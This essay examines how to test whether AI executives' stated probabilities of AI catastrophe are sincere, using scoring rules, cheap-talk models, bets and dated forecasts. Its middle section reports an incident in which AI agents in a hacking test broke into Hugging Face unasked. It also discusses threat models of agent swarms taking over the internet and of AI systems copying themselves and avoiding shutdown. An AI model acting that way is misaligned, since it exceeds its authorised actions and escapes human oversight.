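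An outsider can disagree with Feynman's reasoning, but at least he gives some. A bare change from 43% to 41% would leave people guessing.

Honest people also overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports this pattern in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. An executive whose stated probability hardly changes after a major breakthrough, then jumps after a minor news story, may therefore be making a common human error rather than managing public opinion.

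The comparison works better if the executive says beforehand how the evidence would change their probability. Carlsmith imagines someone who predicts that their probability of doom would be 20% if GPT-6 turned out to be scary smart. They agree that, if this happens, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in case of doom. When the model arrives, their probability is 50% rather than the 20% they predicted, so they are selling for $30 a ticket they now value at $50 (assuming that anyone could collect).

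An interviewer could ask an executive for the same kind of prediction and return to it when the event happens. Felix could still pass by halving his answers both times. But an executive who had memorised only one number would have to improvise a prediction and remember it later. A sincere executive might also fail by misjudging how the event would affect them, as Carlsmith did.

### Before and after a change of interests

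A share offering or a new job can change how much an executive gains by sounding alarmed without changing the danger itself. A sincere speaker's figure should stay the same unless there is new evidence about the danger. If a founder says 25% while seeking government support and 5% just after listing the company's shares, the timing is a reason to doubt the founder's sincerity. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 makes this comparison possible for Amodei, if someone asks him the September 2025 question again.

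But a new interest can change what a person sincerely believes. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied 473 debaters at four international competitions, where the organisers assign people at random to argue for or against a motion. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Before the debates began, the researchers asked them how likely certain factual statements were to be true and which side would win the parallel debates in other rooms. Debaters gave higher probabilities to statements that suited their own side and were more confident that it would win elsewhere.

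The researchers paid the debaters for accuracy, so the debaters probably weren't just being loyal to their team. At two of the competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize from €5 to €50 for some debaters, but this didn't significantly reduce the bias. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour didn't either. The bias was modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation on both measures. More experienced debaters showed less of it in their factual beliefs, but not in their confidence in their side.

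Executives defend a position for years, with far more at stake than a debating prize. At least some of them probably come to believe what they argue, although the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be. Someone whose p(doom) fell from 25% to 5% after a share offering could be sincere and still be wrong because of the money. The comparison can suggest that interests affect what an executive says, but it can't distinguish lying from self-persuasion.

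The change in belief may also come before the new interest, because people who become less worried about AI are probably more willing to run an AI company. Companies also tend to raise money when their technology has just improved, and that improvement is evidence about the risk. A useful comparison is someone who saw the same evidence but had no new interest, such as the head of a rival laboratory that wasn't raising money. If both people's stated probabilities fell by ten points, the share offering would be an unlikely explanation.

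Paul Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI Foundation's board would be a good case to study if his 2023 and 2026 figures covered the same period.

### Steady answers

An executive who gives the same figure for years would raise no suspicion in most of these comparisons. Studies of repeated interviews have found that liars are no less consistent than people telling the truth, although many people judge truthfulness by consistency, as Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag (2014) note in their review, *The inconsistent suspect*. Liars may be consistent because they deliberately repeat what they said before, as Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016) suggest in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, and a p(doom) is much easier to repeat than an alibi.

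A steady number isn't grounds for suspicion either, even though AI has changed so much since 2023. Augenblick and Rabin show that nobody can reject a single series for moving too little, because a rational belief can change only slightly over a long time. Their example is a politician who will lose the election after any gaffe. Each day without one makes victory slightly more likely, so an observer's belief rises slowly until the gaffe or the election. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe to come with no warning could likewise stay close to 25% for years. Rounding also hides changes. An executive who rounds to 10%, 25% or 50% might say "25%" while their credence moves from 20% to 30%.

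Masip and colleagues tried to make a rehearsed story harder to maintain. They asked for specific details, some central and some peripheral, pressed people to answer quickly, and repeated the interview a week later without warning. An interviewer could do something similar with p(doom) by asking how much of a 25% estimate comes from misuse and how much from loss of control, then asking again at a later meeting. If the parts add up to 25% in March and 60% in October while the headline figure stays the same, the executive has probably memorised it. The executive may still believe it, because a person can memorise an honest estimate without working out its parts.

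## Rewarding an honest answer when the catastrophe could never be scored

Someone who always states half their real credence, as Felix does, can pass most comparisons of their past statements. Another approach is to give people a reason to state their real credence. Weather forecasters can have such a reason, because somebody can grade their forecasts the next day with a formula that gives them the best expected score for reporting what they believe. Nobody could grade a forecast of extinction after the event, but there are proposals for rewarding honesty without waiting for the outcome.

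### How a score makes honesty pay

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that grading tempts forecasters to work out which forecast will get the best grade, when they should be working out the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a formula meant to remove the temptation. For a single event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is a penalty, so lower is better. (Brier added up the penalties for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure below.)

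Suppose a forecaster's credence in some event is 20%. Stating 20% brings a penalty of 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. The expected penalties for stating 20% and for stating 5% are:

- 20%: 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16
- 5%: 0.2 × 0.9025 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.1825

Someone with credence *p* who states *q* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Overstating by 15 points adds the same expected penalty as understating by 15 points. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if stating the true credence is the only way to get the best expected score.

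A proper scoring rule can still fail if the prize is badly designed. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) explains that a forecaster's bonus has to be proportional to the score. If only the winner gets a prize, people who are slightly behind should gamble on extreme forecasts, and the leader should play safe. To protect a lead in a 2010 football-prediction tournament at the University of York, MacKay submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. Public reputation probably works more like a winner's prize than a proportional bonus. The one executive who said 60% before a disaster would be famous, while few people would remember who had said 15% and who had said 20%.

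### Why the score fails for extinction

Nobody can collect a penalty after human extinction, so a forecaster with a credence of 20% has an expected penalty of 0.8 × *q*², where *q* is the probability they state. The expected penalty is 0.032 for an honest 20%, 0.002 for 5%, and zero for 0%. For someone with a credence of 60%, it is 0.4 × *q*², which is also smallest at zero, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating 0%, whatever they believe.

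Harsher penalties don't help, because extinction would leave nobody to enforce them. This applies even to the logarithmic score, another common rule, which gives an infinitely bad score to a forecaster who states 0% for something that then happens. MacKay also describes a rule for rare disasters such as earthquakes. The forecaster gives up a share of their normal pay equal to the probability they state, so a forecast of one in ten costs a tenth of it. If an earthquake strikes, they also lose an amount that is much larger if they stated one in a million than if they stated one in ten. The rule is proper for earthquakes because the forecaster is usually still there to pay. For extinction, only the initial deduction would apply, so the forecaster would again do best by stating zero.

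Users of Metaculus, a website where people earn points for accurate forecasts, have also noticed that understating the risk of catastrophe could earn them more points. In the forum discussion *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a commenter was unsure whether to mention this, because forecasters who hadn't thought of it might start doing it, and others might stop being honest because they assumed everyone else was cheating.

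Executives may also gain from overstating the risk. Suppose a speaker earns 0.32 units of publicity or investment for each unit of stated probability, and faces the Brier penalty only if humanity survives. A speaker with credence *p* then does best to state 0.32 / (2 × (1 − *p*)). Someone with a credence of 20% does best to state 20%, but only by coincidence, since someone with a credence of 2% does best to state 16%. If the reward doubles, these figures rise to 40% and 33%. In this example, the stated figure depends far more on the reward for alarm than on the speaker's credence.

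### What a costless number can still convey

In practice nobody applies a Brier score to an executive's p(doom), even though one could be applied if no catastrophe happens. The stated probability is close to what economists call cheap talk, a statement that brings the speaker no direct reward or penalty and that the listener can't check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such statements can convey when the speaker and the listener want partly different things.

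Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain the result with a job applicant who knows her own ability. If a job that was too hard would make her miserable, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, the employer can learn nothing from what she says about it. If she would like the employer to think her slightly abler than she is, her exact claims can't be trusted, because the employer would discount them and she would inflate them further to make up for the discount. But a rough claim can still be credible if the employer only distinguishes "high" from "low", because a low-ability applicant who claimed "high" might end up in a job she couldn't do.

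The same model can be applied to p(doom). Suppose an executive wants the public to believe a figure 10 points above the executive's credence, and the public knows about the 10-point gap. Suppose also that listeners start out thinking every credence from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and that for both sides the harm from an error is proportional to its square. The executive can then send at most two messages. "Low" means a credence below 30%, so listeners settle on 15%, the middle of that range. "High" means a credence above 30%, so they settle on 65%. An executive with a credence of 20% wants listeners to believe 30%. The honest answer, "low", serves that aim better than "high" because 15% is closer to 30% than 65% is.

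With a bias of 2 points, an executive could credibly convey up to five levels of worry, and with a bias of 25 points or more, none. Real audiences don't start out with such open minds, so the cut-offs shouldn't be taken literally. But if the executive's bias were 10 points, listeners should treat "10%" and "25%" as the same answer.

The model also assumes that listeners know which way the speaker is biased. Critics of AI executives disagree about the direction. A listener should adjust a stated 25% downward if executives exaggerate the risk, but upward if they understate it to reassure people. Someone who can't tell which is true learns less from the number than the model suggests.

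There are two reasons not to dismiss the numbers entirely. First, executives share some interests with their audience, since human extinction would kill them too. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) notes that a speaker and a listener with the same interests can communicate everything, while a listener gains nothing from a speaker whose interests are directly opposed. Second, people seem to lie less than these models predict, as Farrell and Rabin acknowledge. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one extreme and, at the other, situations where people can stay silent but can't lie because others can verify what they say. An executive is somewhere in between if lying troubles their conscience, if colleagues know what they really think, or if the law punishes insincere statements to investors.

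### Grading people on how well they predict a careful panel

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly, and recommends also grading people on how well they predict each other's judgements. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe a method in which the organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two teams that don't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. The organiser can pay everyone as soon as both teams have answered.

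The hope is that people will look for the truth because they expect the other team to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, the answer people settle on when they have to match each other without talking.

Forecasters rewarded for agreeing with each other could also settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they all give the same number for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They might all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once each expects the others to give one of these answers, none of them gains by giving a different one. To rule out the lazy answers, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know this, and that everyone expects hard work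 to lead to the same answer.

They tested the method in June 2021 with an online survey about events later that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained, randomly assigned to three groups. One group competed for five $100 prizes for the forecasts closest to what happened. Another competed for the same prizes for the forecasts closest to those of a panel of "superforecasters", people with outstanding results in earlier tournaments. The third group knew that a lottery would decide its prizes.

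On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the group graded on outcomes, −0.52 for the group graded on the panel and −0.34 for the lottery group. The group graded on the panel was therefore about as accurate as the group graded on outcomes. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the group graded on outcomes did slightly better, at −0.61 against −0.51.

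*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, calls these results very promising but notes that the experiment wasn't quite reciprocal, because the participants were predicting a separate expert panel, not another team that was trying to predict them. In a second study, two teams of a dozen expert forecasters did predict each other's estimates of how various policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The review describes this study only as a demonstration, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy the government didn't adopt.

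The participants had no reason to lie about oil prices, which is a bigger limitation for judging executives. The experiment shows that the method gets people to make an effort, but not that it can overcome a motive to deceive.

The method also rewards predicting other people's opinions, so an executive who believes the probability is 40% but expects the panel to say 5% should answer 5%. Karger and colleagues recognise that people may hold back private information that the other team lacks, and suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But outsiders have practically no chance of finding the test results of an unreleased model, and those results may be the main reason an executive's opinion is worth having.

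Careful people can also disagree about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither group changed the other's views much. The specialists' median probability that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 12%, while the superforecasters' was about 2%. The answer most likely to win an executive the prize would therefore depend on which group was on the panel.

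Publicity makes the problem worse. Karger and colleagues recommend keeping the teams anonymous so that friends on opposite sides can't agree on an answer. The heads of the AI companies know one another, and the probabilities they state in public may influence the panel that is supposed to grade them.

### Rewarding answers that are more common than people predicted

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a professor at MIT, proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a way of scoring surveys about opinions that only the respondent can know. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what percentage of the group will choose each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score as

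log (actual share of the group giving the answer / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. For example, if everyone predicts that 20% will say yes, and 30% do, a "yes" scores log(30/20), or about 0.41. A "no" scores log(70/80), or about −0.13.

An honest answer scores well under this formula because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose the question is whether p(doom) is above 20%. A worried executive guesses that 40% of colleagues would say yes, and thinks that those who aren't worried would guess 20%. The executive therefore expects the average prediction to be about 26%. If the true share is 40%, "yes" will be more common than predicted and will score well. An executive who isn't worried can reason the same way and expect "no" to be more common than predicted, and neither has to be in the majority to expect a good score.

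Weaver and Prelec tested whether the method works on people who are paid to exaggerate. They showed 133 people 72 names and terms, 24 of them invented, and asked which ones they recognised. Some participants learned that the top third of them by truth-serum score would earn $25 each. Among the others, the people who got the $25 were chosen at random. Within each group, some people also received 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

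When chance decided who won the $25, paying people 10 cents a claim led them to claim more items, both real and invented. Those competing on truth-serum scores recognised about as many real items as people with no incentive either way but claimed fewer invented ones, even when they also earned 10 cents a claim. The researchers had told them that the scoring rewarded honesty, so they may have been honest because they believed this. But in another experiment, people who received the truth-serum payments without an explanation also became less likely to claim invented items as the survey went on.

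This is better evidence about lying than the test of reciprocal scoring, because the researchers gave some people a reason to lie. But claiming every item would have earned only $7.20, less than a third of the $25 prize, while an executive might gain or lose millions by changing how worried investors are.

The theory also requires a group large enough that one answer hardly affects the totals, and it assumes that people who share an opinion make the same predictions about everyone else. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real respondents meet these conditions exactly, and note that truth-telling is only one of the possible equilibria. An executive answering alone on television has no group. If ten company heads answered together, each would move the result by ten percentage points, and if they answered publicly, the later ones could adjust their answers to the earlier ones.

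The method suits an anonymous survey of a company's senior staff much better. The survey could test Jacob Coxon's claim that people at the top are more frightened than they admit, though it couldn't reveal what any one of them believes.

### Bets in which the sceptic pays first

Two people can bet on the end of the world if the one who expects it to survive pays first, since the pessimist couldn't collect after winning. The pessimist can spend the money in the meantime, and repays it with extra if the world has survived to the agreed date.

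The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if uncontrolled AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world counts as surviving if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, so Yudkowsky would lose even if AI had taken over and left a few people alive there.

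With no interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the probability of doom is 50%, since he receives $100 and has a one in two chance of repaying $200. But $100 invested for thirteen years at 5% above inflation grows to about $189. The $200 is then only slightly more than an ordinary loan would cost, and the break-even probability falls to 1 − 189/200, or about 6%. At 5.5% above inflation, it falls to zero. Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below that level. We therefore can't infer Yudkowsky's p(doom) from the bet without knowing what interest rate he had in mind.

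Yudkowsky commented under the announcement that the bet didn't necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He said he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his, and he jokingly hoped to use Caplan's luck to save the world. The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, apart from putting two well-known people on record. Another reader thought the main uncertainty was whether both sides would remember to settle up in 2030.

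A bet's date matters as much as its odds. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), Caplan announced that he had paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500 plus inflation if the world still exists on the same day in 2030. The money doubles, as it did in the 2017 bet, but in less than four years. At 5% interest, Colbourn breaks even only if the risk is at least 39%, so accepting this bet is a much stronger sign of pessimism than accepting the earlier one.

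Caplan adds that he has never met anyone worried about AI who was borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, which he thinks they would do if they were serious. This argument is unfair to someone with a p(doom) of 20%, who expects an 80% chance of being alive and in debt. It works better against someone who claims to be nearly certain of doom within a few years, although such a person might care more about preventing it than about spending.

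A single bet only shows which side of the break-even point a person is on, but prepayment could in principle restore the Brier score's full incentive. Suppose someone who states a probability *q* receives $1,000 × (2*q* − *q*²) now and repays $1,000 × 2*q* if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, a person with a credence of 20% can expect:

| Stated probability | Received now | Repaid if humanity survives | Expected gain |
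|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 5% | $97.50 | $100 | $17.50 |
| **20%** | **$360** | **$400** | **$40** |
| 40% | $640 | $800 | $0 |

The honest answer is the best one, even though nobody collects anything after a catastrophe.

This only works if receiving the money early matters to the person. A billionaire who gets $360 today won't live any differently before the end of the world, so the advance is worth practically nothing to them. Larger stakes would help, but they would have to be enormous. Suppose an executive owns $1 billion of shares, and stating 40% instead of 20% would raise their value by 0.1%, or $1 million. The payments would have to be 25,000 times larger to cancel that gain, which means advancing $9 million to an executive who honestly says 20%. Even then, if the share price rose in proportion to the stated figure, saying 30% would pay better than saying 20%.

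Beliefs about the future of money can also distort the answer. Musk expects money to stop mattering by 2036. If he means it, he should accept almost any advance that he has to repay in 2037, even if his p(doom) is zero.

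## Forecasts on dated events that can be checked

Nobody can grade a forecast of extinction, but many events that should change an executive's p(doom) could happen within a year or two. Forecasts of those events can be scored with an ordinary Brier score if they are operationalized, meaning that each one gives a probability and a date, and defines the event precisely enough for a third party to say whether it happened.

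### From a worry to a question

To turn a worry into a forecast, someone has to name an event, set a date, choose the source that will be used to judge whether the event happened, and write a rule for doubtful cases. Leaving out any of these makes it easy to argue about the result afterwards.

In early 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. A year later, Fortune (2026) judged this largely true of Anthropic itself. The forecast had a date but didn't specify whose code it covered, so someone who counted only Anthropic's code and someone who included every bank's could reach opposite verdicts. "Up to 90%" also sets no minimum, so a share of 20% would technically satisfy it.

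A checkable version of the forecast might be that an outside auditor will find that AI wrote at least 90% of the lines added to Anthropic's main code base in December 2025. It would include a rule for counting lines that AI drafted and a person rewrote. This version could be proved wrong, though it is less striking than the original and covers only one company.

### Amodei's warning read as a forecast

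Amodei's September 2026 warning about the internet is harder to turn into a forecast. He was reacting to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but about equally misaligned swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A botnet is a network of devices that an attacker controls remotely, usually without their owners noticing.

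The press changed the claim slightly. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, wrote that swarms could take over the internet "as soon as six months from now", omitting the later end of the period. The Associated Press report on ABC7 made the danger depend on companies not devoting more time to safeguards, but in the essay the phrase about missing guardrails applies to how much worse the damage would get afterwards. The AP's reading is reasonable, since the essay argues for slowing down so that safety work can catch up.

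Security experts immediately disagreed about the warning, partly because they took it to mean different things. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who thought that taking over the whole internet was nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. She added that the more useful question was what "take over" means operationally. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel said that swarms could cause many billions of dollars in damage today by compromising a few widely used software providers. Both could be right, because an attack could do that much damage without taking over the internet.

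"The entire internet" therefore needs a threshold. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had together infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and routers, according to DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese article on the warning. The threshold has to be higher than 3 million, which ordinary criminals have already reached, but lower than every device on earth, which would make the answer obviously no.

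The forecast also has to specify how many days count as "persistent." A swarm that controlled a hundred million devices for only an afternoon wouldn't match what Amodei described. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that an AI swarm needs models and computing power to keep running, and that the provider of a commercial model can cut the swarm off.

The most important words are "could be capable". A capability can exist without anybody using it, so a quiet year would not show that Amodei was wrong. His warning supports at least two different questions, shown here with illustrative thresholds:

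| | A takeover happens | The capability exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Event** | AI agents that nobody told to spread control at least 100 million devices for 30 days in a row | A swarm of AI agents seizes at least 90% of a large, varied and sealed test network and holds it for 30 days against human defenders |
| **Deadline** | 12 September 2027 | 12 September 2027 |
| **Source** | A public finding by a national cybersecurity agency | A public report by METR or a government evaluator |
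| **Doubtful cases** | Three security researchers, chosen in advance, decide by majority; if nobody has established who controlled the devices by March 2028, the answer is no | The same three decide whether the network was varied enough; if nobody runs the test, the question is void |

Someone could sincerely give the takeover a 2% chance and the capability 60%. Amodei gave neither a probability, and "my worry" fits almost any figure, so no outcome could show that his warning was wrong. If he had given the capability 60% and the swarm had failed a fair test, his Brier penalty would have been 0.36, against 0.0025 for a sceptic who had said 5%. If the swarm had succeeded, his penalty would have been 0.16 and the sceptic's about 0.90. One result wouldn't prove either of them unreasonable, but a dozen such questions would begin to show which of them forecasts better.

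Safeguards make forecasts harder to score. If companies slow down and the predicted harm doesn't occur, Amodei can say that the warning worked, and critics can say that it was hype. Two conditional forecasts would avoid this, one assuming that the leading companies sign an agreement by March 2027 to limit their pace and one assuming that they don't. The judges would score only the forecast whose condition was met.

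### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether questions about the next few years can help answer questions about the end of the century. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, with deadlines from 2024 to 2100. The institute offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts.

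The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median probabilities for all causes together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give those for AI alone. Catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity, and all the figures are for 2100:

| Group | Catastrophe, any cause | Extinction, any cause | Catastrophe from AI | Extinction from AI |
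|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (AI experts in the last two columns) | 20% | 6% | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 2.13% | 0.38% |

The experts' median for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of paid argument hardly changed the gap. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they no longer remembered the details well. Another doubted that comment threads were suited to such a complicated subject. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical of the group.

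Three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters and the experts had both underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

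The experts' advantage on AI did not carry over to the other subjects. Both groups expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, for example, and their accuracy across all the resolved questions was nearly identical. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The rule benefited from the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen, and an executive could build a good record the same way by giving a 2% chance to each disaster on a long list. A useful set of questions needs to include some events that the forecaster thinks have a real chance of happening.

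### Finding out why people disagree

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller and more intensive adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues, who published the results in 2024, recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI catastrophe and 11 who were concerned about it. They chose people who disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group a median of 31. Some of that time was spent in one-on-one video calls where each person had to summarise the other's view.

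Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their figures, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown had begun to look more likely. These written reasons suggest that the sceptics' arguments don't account for the whole drop.

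The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, made ten-minute forecasts on the most promising and spent about an hour each on four finalists. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

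Even this carefully written crux did not define "avoiding shutdown" precisely. One reader asked whether it meant renting computers from several cloud companies, so that new copies could replace any that were shut down, or breaking into secured private computing centres. The second would be much harder, so a forecaster could reasonably give the two very different probabilities.

No question about 2030 that the participants tried accounted for most of their disagreement about 2100. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were close, though. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI at 40%, and the sceptics at 30%. The sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, and the concerned group in 2045. Much of the apparent dispute over whether AI is dangerous was therefore about timing.

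### Conditional trees

The institute's third method starts with the feared long-run outcome and works back to earlier events. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person for the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, then for earlier events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would considerably change that probability. The result is called a tree because each event splits the future into a branch where it happens and a branch where it doesn't, and the interviewee can name further events on either branch.

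The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions. For example, they used a fear that AI will quietly disempower people to write a question about what AI systems do in any country by 2030. The answer would be yes if any of several events happened, such as AI freezing assets in a way that affects at least 1% of the population for over a year, or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

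Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if it did or didn't happen. McCaslin and colleagues used the answers to calculate each question's value of information, which depends on how likely the event is and how much it would change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would move to 90% after an event with a one in a thousand chance. Multiplying that 80-point change by the event's probability gives 0.08 points. An event with a 9% chance that would move the same forecaster to 30% gives 1.8 points, so it is much more worth watching.

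The best question scored 6.34% on a scale where 100% means learning whether extinction happens. It asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and people would fail to respond effectively. The best of ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The exact ratio means little because it comes from only eight raters making quick guesses about tiny probabilities. The raters were also predicting how their own minds would change, and nobody will know whether they were right until more of the questions have answers.

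Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the most informative questions to the public, along with the extinction question and conditional forecasts that link them. An executive could do the same interview in an afternoon. Questions with deadlines of a year or two would be preferable, because many of the original ones run to 2050 or 2070.

### How a conditional forecast commits its author

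Suppose Gita, who runs an AI company, puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%. She says that it would be 30% if an evaluator reported by 12 September 2027 that a swarm had taken over a test network, and 8% if no such report came. Her overall figure has to be the average of the other two, weighted by the probability *e* that she gives to the report:

10% = 30% × *e* + 8% × (1 − *e*), so *e* = 2/22, or about 9%.

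She has made a dated forecast without being asked for one. An interviewer can check it later in the same conversation by asking how likely the report is. If she says 40%, her figures are inconsistent, because 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 8% is 16.8%, not 10%. Either she thinks catastrophe is more than 10% likely, or the report would change her estimate less than she claims. She may have made a careless estimate, but she now has to correct one of the numbers.

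If the report comes out, Gita should move to about 30%. She can still say 12%, but she has to explain why. She might say that governments reacted more strongly than she had expected, or that the swarm succeeded only because of a fault in the test, and other people can examine either claim. If she says she always thought such a result was likely and it changes nothing, she contradicts her earlier answers.

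If the event doesn't happen, her figure should, other things being equal, have gradually fallen to 8% by the deadline. She considers this outcome about ten times as likely as the event. Rounding can easily hide a two-point drop, so better tests use events that have a middling chance of happening and would change her figure substantially either way.

### Shane Legg's dates for human-level AI

Shane Legg has given dated forecasts for longer than almost any other executive, though for human-level AI rather than for catastrophe. In the same 2011 LessWrong session where he gave his 5% to 50% estimate, he put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming that no disaster halted progress. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still gave it a 50% chance by 2028. By November 2026 he gave "Minimal AGI" a more than 50% chance of arriving before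 2028, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By "Minimal AGI" he means, roughly, an AI agent that can do the mental tasks people can typically do.

Legg's estimate of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 seemed not to change for twelve years, but that doesn't mean his beliefs stayed the same. In 2011 he gave a 40% chance that human-level AI would arrive between 2018 and 2028. If that 40% is spread evenly over the decade, someone who had since learned only that it hadn't yet arrived would have put the chance of its arriving by 2028 at about 25% in October 2023 and about 8% in late November 2026. Legg said 50% on the first date and 65% on the second, so either the progress he had seen made him much more confident or he had grown attached to the date.

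The label also changed from "human-level" to "Minimal AGI". If the new label is easier to meet, some of the rise from 50% to 65% comes from the change in definition. The Persuasion Tournament handled this problem by naming a judge. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists by 2030, which the superforecasters gave 1% and the experts 9%. If Legg also named a judge, somebody could score his 65% forecast in January 2028.

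Legg's forecast covers only one part of a p(doom), the arrival of human-level AI. In 2011 he gave a 5% to 50% chance of extinction-level consequences within a year of that arrival. If he still thought so, a 65% chance that human-level AI arrives before 2028 would put the risk from AI that arrives by then at roughly 3% to 33%. Nearly all of the width of that range comes from the 2011 estimate, so even a perfect record on arrival dates would not narrow it.

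Other company leaders have also forecast the pace of AI fairly well. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Company leaders had expected slightly too much progress, AI experts somewhat too little, and superforecasters and the public much too little. Todd was more bullish than most, but still predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September.

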